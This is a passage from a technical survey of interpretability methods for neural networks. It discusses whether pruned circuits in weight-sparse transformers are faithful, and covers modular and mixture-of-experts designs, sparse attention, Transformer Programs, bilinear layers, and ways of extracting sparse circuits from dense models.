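Individual nodes also behaved differently in the pruned circuits and the full model. In a circuit for the task with two names, one node was negative on female names and near zero on male ones. In the full model, it was near zero on female names and positive on male ones. This difference may be fairly harmless, since removing an input that is active on all names could shift the node's values without affecting how it separates the genders. Another node in a circuit for the same task is harder to explain this way. After pruning, its activation on the last token indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model it did not depend on that name. A node that detected questions in a pruned circuit also failed to detect them in the full model.

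The remaining test examined new inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences with one male and one female name, in which the pronoun refers to the first person mentioned. Two rules fit all such sentences:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does *not* match the second name.

The rule based on the first name and the rule based on the second disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when mia was at the park, rita hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model was right 89% of the time on sentences with different genders and 81% of the time on sentences with the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name.

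Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, so they used the rule based on the second name. Nobody could have detected this from their loss on the pruning data. The bracket circuit passed a similar test, but that doesn't establish that pruning usually finds circuits that generalise like the model.

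Simplifications other than masks can also misrepresent a model, making it look worse or better than it is. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified their attention. Keeping only four dimensions of the queries and keys preserved nearly all predictions on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which made the attention focus on a single token, slightly outperformed the full model on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

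### The normalisation loophole

Part of the explanation may be how transformers rescale the residual stream. Before computing the final scores, a transformer normalises the stream by dividing it by its overall size. Removing nodes makes the stream smaller, so this division enlarges whatever remains.

Suppose the full model's stream has a component of 3 in the direction that favours the right answer and a perpendicular component of 4. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length makes the useful component 0.6. If pruning leaves a useful component of 0.3 and a perpendicular one of 0.1, the length is about 0.32 and the useful component becomes about 0.95 after division. A circuit that keeps a tenth of the useful signal can therefore be more confident than the full model. The other nine tenths may come from many nodes that the circuit leaves out.

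Drori closed this loophole by recording the full model's scaling factors on each input and using them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better to sentences with two names of the same gender in a model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in one with 1,024. He tuned the settings only once for each model and task, so any luck in that choice affects all 100 runs. Freezing the scaling factors seems reasonable, but it isn't enough to make the circuits faithful.

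### Faulty pruning or faulty models

Drori considers his results evidence of a problem with the pruning algorithm, and not much evidence about weight-sparse training. The full models he tested may well contain simple mechanisms that a better search would find. He also suspects that his switch to zero ablation made the circuits less faithful. With mean ablation, pronoun matching took about 100 nodes, which he considers a lot for such a simple task. A commenter on his post reports that mean ablation generally produced smaller circuits than zero ablation in other experiments, the opposite of what Drori found, so it is unclear how far his results apply to Gao and colleagues' models.

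The 16-fold difference is still a valid measure of what this pruning method finds, but it would be good evidence that the *mechanisms* are simpler only if faithful circuits differed in size by a similar factor. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with an algorithm that rewards faithfulness, which first requires a way to measure faithfulness. He tried counting how many of a model's 20 most important nodes appear in the circuit, and every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and may only have kept the activations in their usual range, so he isn't convinced that this is the right measure.

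A researcher who works on decomposing weights replied that the problem is removing all the other nodes at once. If a circuit contributes 1 to the right answer and two nodes outside it contribute 3 and −3, removing both nodes leaves the total at 1, so they look irrelevant. Removing only the node that contributes 3 changes the total to −2, which shows that the node matters. A search over thousands of nodes can find many such cancellations.

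The proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or to let an adversary choose the subset whose removal raises the loss most. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever subset is removed. An adversary that could choose a different subset for each input might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so it has to choose one subset for a whole batch. The commenter expects this to remove the need to freeze the normalisation. Methods for decomposing weights already use random ablation during training.

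Even a better search may not identify a unique circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits each preserving performance on the same task. The strong form also requires little overlap between them, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two ten-edge circuits that share two edges have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. The model might contain two mechanisms for the task, or at least one circuit might be an artifact of the search, and task performance alone can't distinguish these cases.

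Sheng and Fu found that the measured overlap between circuits also depends on how they are compared. They extracted circuits for logic proofs from a dense model and from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits from the two models shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Many attention heads had tied scores. The circuits shared most of their ten highest-scoring heads when a fixed rule broke the ties, but far fewer when the ties were broken at random.

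The same study also contains evidence that pruned circuits carry real information about a model. Some proofs combine several logical rules, and their circuits include nodes that are absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these extra nodes in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the individual rules mostly intact. Pruning therefore found nodes that matter specifically for combining rules, although the ablation doesn't show what each node does.

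### Testing weights without pruning

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract, describes a study that tested weights one at a time instead of searching for a circuit. A language model wrote short programs describing when a weight matters. Each test removed a single weight and left the others in place, so the effects of many removed nodes could not cancel each other out.

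The programs can use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. The researchers score them on text that the language model has not seen. A program that applies to a random half of all tokens would score about 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.75.

The full paper reports that 12 to 31% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have a short description that passes. The conference abstract gives 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for two dense ones. The lower shares of 15.0% and 9.6% for the two sparse models come from the stricter test on ten separate samples of text.

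Across the repeated text samples, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable in the sparse models. In the dense Pythia-70m it was 47%, so roughly half of the apparent differences between its weights were noise from the choice of text. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

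One of the weights tested, part of the string-closing circuit, makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. The best program that used only the current token scored −0.98, since the same quote mark can open or close a string. A program that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. This result supports one part of the circuit on ordinary Python code, without relying on pruning.

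Testing individual weights can also reveal more about a neuron than its activations do. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech. Some of its 86 input weights raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. In the Python model, a neuron that detects numbers has separate inputs for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

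The programs don't explain how a weight works with other weights, so even a large share of readable weights would not by itself amount to a circuit. Most of the programs check a single token, and they can't directly express a property such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Removing one weight at a time can also make two weights that do the same job both look unimportant, because the model may lose little when only one is missing.

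## Restricting the architecture: modules, attention and program-like layers

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has, but training can still arrange them in any way. Other methods restrict the arrangement, or the operations a layer can perform, so that people know in advance what kinds of parts to look for. These restrictions constrain the model itself rather than a description of it. Most apply from the start of training, but researchers can also add sparse attention to an existing model by training it further.

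### Short connections and separate modules

If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their weights, the network still computes the same function. Ordinary training therefore has no reason to put neurons that work together side by side, and a module made of such neurons can be hard to spot. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give each neuron a position and make long connections expensive. The layers form parallel rows, with positions from 0 to 1 along each row. A connection has the length

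$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the positions of its two neurons and $y$ is the distance between rows. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of $d\,|w|$ over all weights $w$. With $A = 0$ this is an ordinary L1 penalty. In several experiments $A$ was 2 and $y$ was 0.1, so a weight of 0.5 cost 0.05 if its neurons had the same position and 0.55 if they were half a row apart. Every 200 steps, the program also swapped neurons within a layer if that shortened the connections, because gradient descent alone can leave long connections in place.

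One network that had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$ from four inputs split into two parts, one for each formula. Another network learned the distance between two points, and one of its layers had a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the squared distance. The diagrams can make such networks look simpler than they are, because the thickness of each line is proportional to the weight, and the lines for small weights are too thin to see.

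Separate modules can also depend on each other in ways that a diagram doesn't show. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them reduced its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if the modules voted independently, removing one would probably reduce accuracy less.

The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error rose about eightfold on one of the three formula tasks and about elevenfold on another, although it stayed small. Every experiment ran on an ordinary processor within two hours, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

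Training can instead penalise connections between groups of neurons, whatever their length. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes training methods that encourage a network to divide into weakly connected clusters, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks. Uneven weights can make any network look clustered, so the study also compares each network with copies whose weights have been shuffled. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the length penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and added methods for finding modules and working out what they do.

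### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models already have a modular design. In a mixture-of-experts layer, $N$ small networks called experts take the place of one large MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and the routing weight $g_i$ is zero for every expert that the router didn't choose. Developers use this design mainly to save computation. It may also help interpretability, because two features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other inside that layer.

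Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea with an extension of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. They compared a dense model that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions with models that split the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts used less superposition. The dense model reconstructed its inputs better, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, but the gap became small with more experts. Less superposition doesn't guarantee readable neurons, because features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with neurons.

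In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of one to 64 neurons in 12 language models. For each concept, they tried every layer and every expert and reported the best result. A single neuron in an expert was often nearly as good as a larger group, while dense models usually needed several neurons. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

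Some of the experts' advantage may come from how they were tested. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Testing every expert in a mixture also gives more chances to find a good neuron. Size alone is less likely to explain the result, because in a comparison of two related models with about seven billion parameters each, the mixture did better while using only about one billion parameters per token.

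Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to label hundreds of entire experts. Many seemed to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The labels don't explain how the experts perform these tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues mention two designs meant to make experts easier to interpret. MoE-X uses wide, sparsely active experts, while Monet uses so many experts that researchers can edit a model's abilities by controlling which ones are active.

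Mixtures of experts might also reduce the large amount of compute that weight-sparse training needs. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model could have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition if each token used only some of them. They draw an analogy with their finding that sparse weights let a model have more active units before its features become polysemantic. They are interested in combining mixtures of experts with sparse weights but did not test this.

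### Attention with few links between tokens

An ordinary attention head gives some weight to every token it can see, because the softmax function that calculates the weights never returns exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate to each link between two tokens:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,v_j.$$

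Here $q_i$ is the query of the token receiving information, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of the token supplying it. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into a probability, and the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The ordinary attention weight is $s_{ij}$. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but only the first token's gate is 1, its output is 0.7 times the first token's value.

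The method starts with a trained model and continues training it to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}\,|A_l|$ is the expected number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the loss for predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is a limit on that loss. Because an open gate counts as one link regardless of how strong the link is, this is an L0 penalty. The program adjusts the balance automatically. When the loss is below the limit, the pressure to close gates increases, and when the loss is above the limit, accuracy counts for more. An additional term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

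Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (seven billion). GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, fewer than ten per head in a sequence of 64 tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287. Perplexity therefore rose by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo, so the abstract's claim that the models retain their original loss is slightly exaggerated. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks changed little. The OLMo experiment used sequences of 512 tokens, and Draye and colleagues leave tasks that need dense or long-range attention to future work.

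The circuits also became smaller. The researchers ranked attention heads by their effect on the model's preference for the right answer, then kept the fewest needed to explain 90% of that preference. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Part of the reduction in links is automatic because a closed gate can't be part of a circuit, so the smaller reduction in heads is probably a better guide to how much simpler the computation became.

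Fewer links also make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection between features for "large" and the prediction "small", while more than 40 heads were involved in the original. Calculating a graph of these connections took minutes instead of hours.

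These circuits describe the retrained model. Further training can reorganise a model's connections, so the original GPT-2 may use a different mechanism to complete the same prompt. The method also leaves the MLP layers dense, so researchers still need transcoders or something similar to interpret them.

### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, impose much stricter limits, so that a program can translate the trained network into Python code. They build on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Their networks follow three rules:

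- The residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each attention head or MLP reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one, so no two results overlap.
- For each possible value of the query variable, an attention head looks for one particular value of the key variable. It copies information from the nearest token that matches, or from the start of the sequence if there is no match. A second type of head counts the matches.
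- Each MLP is a lookup table with two input variables.

The variables are one-hot, meaning a variable with ten possible values takes up ten numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A small program with two heads shows how this works. Its input alternates between letters and digits and ends with a letter, and its task is to give the digit that followed that letter earlier. For "b3c4a3c", the answer is 4.

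| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| Copied by head 1 | start | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

Head 1 copies the previous token to each position. At position 7 the token is "c", so head 2 attends to position 4, where head 1 copied a "c", and copies the token there, "4". The residual stream holds four variables (the token, its position and the outputs of the two heads) with ten possible values each, so it contains 40 numbers at each position, exactly four of which are 1.

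The program was right on every held-out test example. At position 9, the last one, head 1 copies the start marker instead of the token at position 8, but this is harmless because the program never needs that value.

Choices like "read this variable" have no gradient, so training begins with random mixtures of the options. As a setting called the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01, the mixtures sharpen into single choices. After training, the most probable option for each choice is written out as code. The weights of the final classifier remain ordinary numbers.

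Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks, with sequences of up to 8 tokens for most tasks and 16 for the two with brackets. They reported the share of output tokens that were right, but a program that makes one mistake in a sorted list gets most of the tokens right and still gives the wrong answer. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) therefore also reports how often the whole answer was right. Lee and colleagues trained 240 models for each task, and the table gives their best results before they changed the training data.

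| Task | Correct tokens, Friedman and colleagues | Correct tokens, Lee and colleagues | Correct whole answers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count the symbols that share a frequency | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
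| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Add numbers of up to two digits | not tested | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Both the programs and ordinary transformers became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum input length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16 each, but the programs fell further behind. In the hardest case, the gap was more than 50 percentage points.

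The problem seems to lie in training, because the allowed operations are often sufficient. For example, a program can reverse a sequence of any length by finding its end, subtracting each position from the length and copying the token at the resulting position. But at length 16, a model trained from a random start got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention heads and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When either head had to learn which variables to read, accuracy stayed below 45%.

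Turning mixtures into single choices can also make a working model less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that one addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right partway through training, but the code extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. More two-digit examples, a larger model and other changes raised the best addition result to 76.30%.

On real text, the programs did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. Friedman and colleagues report that the program had an F1 score of 76.1 for finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But on three of four text classification tasks, a method that ignores word order came within about a percentage point of the program, so these tasks may not require much computation.

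A newer approach applies the same idea to ordinary transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then search for a small part that is sufficient for the task. This constrains the description of the model rather than the model itself. They often found simple programs in small transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. The result suggests that some networks learn program-like solutions without being forced to, although a sufficient part isn't always the mechanism the full model uses.

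### Bilinear layers

An MLP is hard to analyse from its weights because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. Many current language models use a gated version, which multiplies two sets of values together after passing one through such a function. A bilinear layer leaves the function out:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies inputs together, but every output is now a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to analyse the weights without running the model on any data.

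They first choose an output direction of interest, such as the score for a particular digit. The weights then give a symmetric matrix $Q$ with one entry for each pair of inputs, and the output in that direction is

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvectors $v_i$ of $Q$ are perpendicular, and each contributes separately to the output. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly $v_i$ affects the output and whether it raises or lowers it. If a few eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than the rest, a few input patterns explain most of the output.

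For example, suppose the output is the product $x_1x_2$, which acts as an AND for inputs that are 0 or 1. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

One eigenvector measures the sum of the inputs and the other measures their difference. If only $x_1$ is 1, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, only the sum contributes and the output is 1.

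Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It becomes active only when a negation occurs together with a feature that favours negative words. Its matrix has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 on active inputs for most of the other features they examined in three models.

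In classifiers of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors often looked like pen strokes, and they were similar across training runs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that made the classifier mistake one digit for another. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions, although digit classifiers are very simple.

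Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models reached the same loss as gated ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best gated layers, and proposes a new activation function to close the gap while keeping the useful structure of the weights.

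Choosing the output directions is a larger problem. The last layer has obvious ones because it produces the model's predictions. For earlier layers, Pearce and colleagues used SAE latents, which depend on a data set and may not be the features the model uses. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, but a network's real features don't have to be.

Analysing several layers together is harder still, because each layer multiplies the products from the one before. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a stack of bilinear layers as a tree of smaller tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which avoids writing out every combination of inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses a similar structure to compare networks by their weights, and extends the bilinear form to attention. It describes transformers that are bilinear throughout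 as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the idea to describe existing models, by replacing the linear latents of an SAE with polynomial ones whose weights directly reveal the curved shapes they represent.

### Whether readable parts amount to an explanation

A restricted design has limited use unless it works on difficult tasks and in large models. Even then, translating a layer into code or ordinary language is not by itself an explanation.

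Transformer Programs are hard to scale up. Their training often fails on longer inputs even when a simple solution exists, and the code grows quickly. The best programs for the original seven tasks had between 324 and 9,975 lines, or 160 to 892 after automatic simplification. They are also slow to verify. Verifying one of Lee and colleagues' programs took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and didn't finish within eight hours for length eight. Sparse attention has worked on a model with seven billion parameters, and mixtures of experts are already common in large models, but these looser restrictions leave more of the computation unexplained.

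Lee and colleagues give an example of the gap between code and explanation. Given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a frequency-ranking program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. For the middle answer, one attention head correctly counted four 4s. The classifier then combined this count with everything else that the program had calculated:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
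|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the program would have ranked the right answer first by a small margin. The code for the count is correct and easy to read, but the way the classifier weighs the count causes the mistake. Lee and colleagues could explain this one error, but not how the program ranks symbols in general. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components, and reading them one at a time doesn't show how they work together.

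Readable code was more useful for the simpler task of counting each symbol's occurrences. One program got every answer in its test set right but returned six when the input contained seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven among its possible answers, because seven was never an answer in the training data. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then gave correct answers for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. The missing label was not the only fault, since a similar model trained without the added examples had also failed on inputs that contained a symbol six times, even though six was one of its possible answers.

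## Sparse weights for models already trained

Training a weight-sparse model takes a lot of compute, and its circuits explain only that model. OpenAI suggests either making this training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues have tried extraction by training a sparse model as a partner to a dense one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the dense model's own matrices as products of sparse ones. Both methods constrain a description of the dense model, although the sparse partner is also a language model itself.

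### A sparse partner connected by bridges

Gao and colleagues connect the sparse model to a trained dense one with a bridge before each attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$ and a decoder $g_i$. The encoder turns the dense model's residual stream $h_i^{\text{d}}$ into an estimate of the sparse model's stream $h_i^{\text{s}}$ by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. The decoder is a linear map in the other direction.

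A bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the residual channels of another model. Unlike ordinary SAE latents, these channels must also let a network with few connections compute the next set of channels from them, so there is reason to hope they are better units for circuits.

The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, and three further terms tie it to the dense model. One is the error of the translations in both directions, relative to the size of the target:

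$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\,h_i^{\text{s}}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\,h_i^{\text{d}}\big).$$

The others come from mixed passes, in which one model begins the calculation and the other finishes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{d}\to\text{s}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{s}\to\text{d}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big).$$

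Here $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the sparse and dense models from sublayer $i$ onwards, and $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's normal prediction. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they match. In a mixed pass, for example, the dense model might run its first three sublayers, after which an encoder translates the result and the sparse model runs the remaining sublayers. The mixed passes penalise translations that lose something later layers depend on, even if the squared error is small.

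Two four-layer models have eight sublayers each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose which model to use for each sublayer. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of these mixtures, but they use only those that switch between models once.

### Two steering tests

If the partner represents things as the dense model does, a change to one of its channels should have a matching change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues compare a channel's value $a_t$ at each token $t$ with its value $a_t'$ on a contrasting prompt, and add

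$$\Delta_t = s\,(a_t' - a_t)\,g_c$$

to the input of the dense model's corresponding sublayer. The vector $g_c$ is the bridge's direction for that channel, rescaled because the two residual streams differ in size, and $s$ is a steering strength from 0 to 1. If a channel is 2 on a double quote and −1 on a single one, full strength adds $-3g_c$ at that token and half strength adds $-1.5g_c$.

Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, but each paired it with a different sparse model. In one test, the channel distinguished double from single quotes at the input to the last attention layer. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and steering the channel towards its value for a single quote steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

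In the other test, the right continuation is a colon after `while True` and a newline after `return True`. The channel, at the input to the last MLP layer, is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. When the researchers took a prompt ending in `return True` and steered the channel towards its value for `while True`, a colon became more likely, but less steeply than the single quote had. This may be because the dense model also stores the type of line somewhere this channel doesn't reach, or because the bridge translates the channel less accurately.

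Gao and colleagues describe the edits as at least partly successful and the experiment as a preliminary exploration. It covers two hand-picked channels and one small dense model.

A successful edit is evidence that the dense model's later layers use the bridge's direction in roughly the way the sparse model uses its channel, but it gives little evidence of how the dense model computed that direction. The loss compares the two models only at the boundaries between sublayers, so every matching term could be zero even if an MLP in the sparse model used three neurons where the dense model used 300 in a different arrangement. Transcoders have the same weakness, though the bridges limit it to one sublayer at a time.

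Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have high losses on largely the same tokens. Their losses correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence of shared mechanisms, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

Explaining a dense model this way also requires a faithful circuit in the sparse partner, and Jacob Drori showed in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that pruning can fail to find one. Little follow-up work exists. In *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, asher577, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained a two-layer sparse model with bridges to one of Drori's small dense models. One in 64 of the sparse model's weights is nonzero, and training took three billion tokens even at this size. The published description gives no measure of how well the bridges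 translate.

### Writing a matrix as a product of sparse matrices

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) needs no partner. It takes one weight matrix $W$ of the dense model, with a row for each input and a column for each output, and looks for two sparse matrices whose product is close to it:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit. For an input $h$, written as a row vector, unit $i$ calculates a single number $z_i = hA_{:,i}$ and adds $z_iB_{i,:}$ to the output. The nonzero entries of $A$ and $B$ are the unit's connections. In a small example, two units are enough:

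$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&0.1\\2&4&2&-0.1\\0.1&1&3&2\\-0.1&-1&-3&-2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&0\\0&1&3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit adds the first input to twice the second and writes to the first three outputs. The other subtracts the fourth input from the third and writes to the last three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1) the units have the values 3 and 1, so the output is 3 × (1, 2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3, 2) = (3, 7, 6, 2). The original matrix gives (3.1, 7, 6, 2). Ablating one unit leaves the other's contribution unchanged.

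Yan and colleagues choose $A$ and $B$ to minimise the error on activations recorded from the model,

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K,$$

and report the limit $K$ as a sparsity $s = 1 - K/\lVert W\rVert_0$. The example has 10 nonzero entries in place of 16, so $s$ is 0.375. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximate method from model compression, called Double Sparse Factorization. It starts with the identity matrix as one factor and a pruned, rescaled copy of $W$ as the other. It then improves each factor in turn while holding the other fixed, by solving a least-squares problem, keeping the largest entries and correcting for what the cut removed.

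A variant needs no data and minimises $\lVert W - AB\rVert_F^2$, the squared error in the weights. On one GPT-2 matrix at $s = 0.75$, it left a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But that version preserved the model's predictions better at high sparsity, because it puts its limited connections where they matter for typical inputs.

### Accuracy and circuit size

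Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of five models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B. They compared SWD with transcoders and with a method that splits the weights into parts that few inputs need. They changed the weight-splitting method's training objective because the original version did not reproduce the model closely enough for a comparison. The table gives the text each method used and the resulting change in the model's loss. The SWD results use $s = 0.5$, and the transcoder results are for the narrower of two transcoders.

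| Model | SWD | Transcoder | Parts that few inputs need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 tokens, +0.0009 | 2.0 million, +0.0005 | 4.2 million, +0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens, +0.0007 | 25.2 million, +0.0015 | 16.8 million, +0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens, −0.0004 | 134 million, +0.0004 | 200 million, +0.0018 |

SWD needs far less text, but the study doesn't compare computing time, so the saving in computation is unknown. The loss is also a lenient test when only one matrix changes. At $s = 0.75$, the GPT-2 matrix was off by about 40%, yet the model's loss rose by only 0.008.

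To find circuits, the researchers scored each unit by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the highest-scoring units, fixed the rest at their average activations, and tested the result on new examples. They also ran a version that set the rest to zero, using a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year. SWD at $s = 0.75$ needed 12,303 connections to keep the full preference for right answers, and the narrow transcoder needed 184,320.

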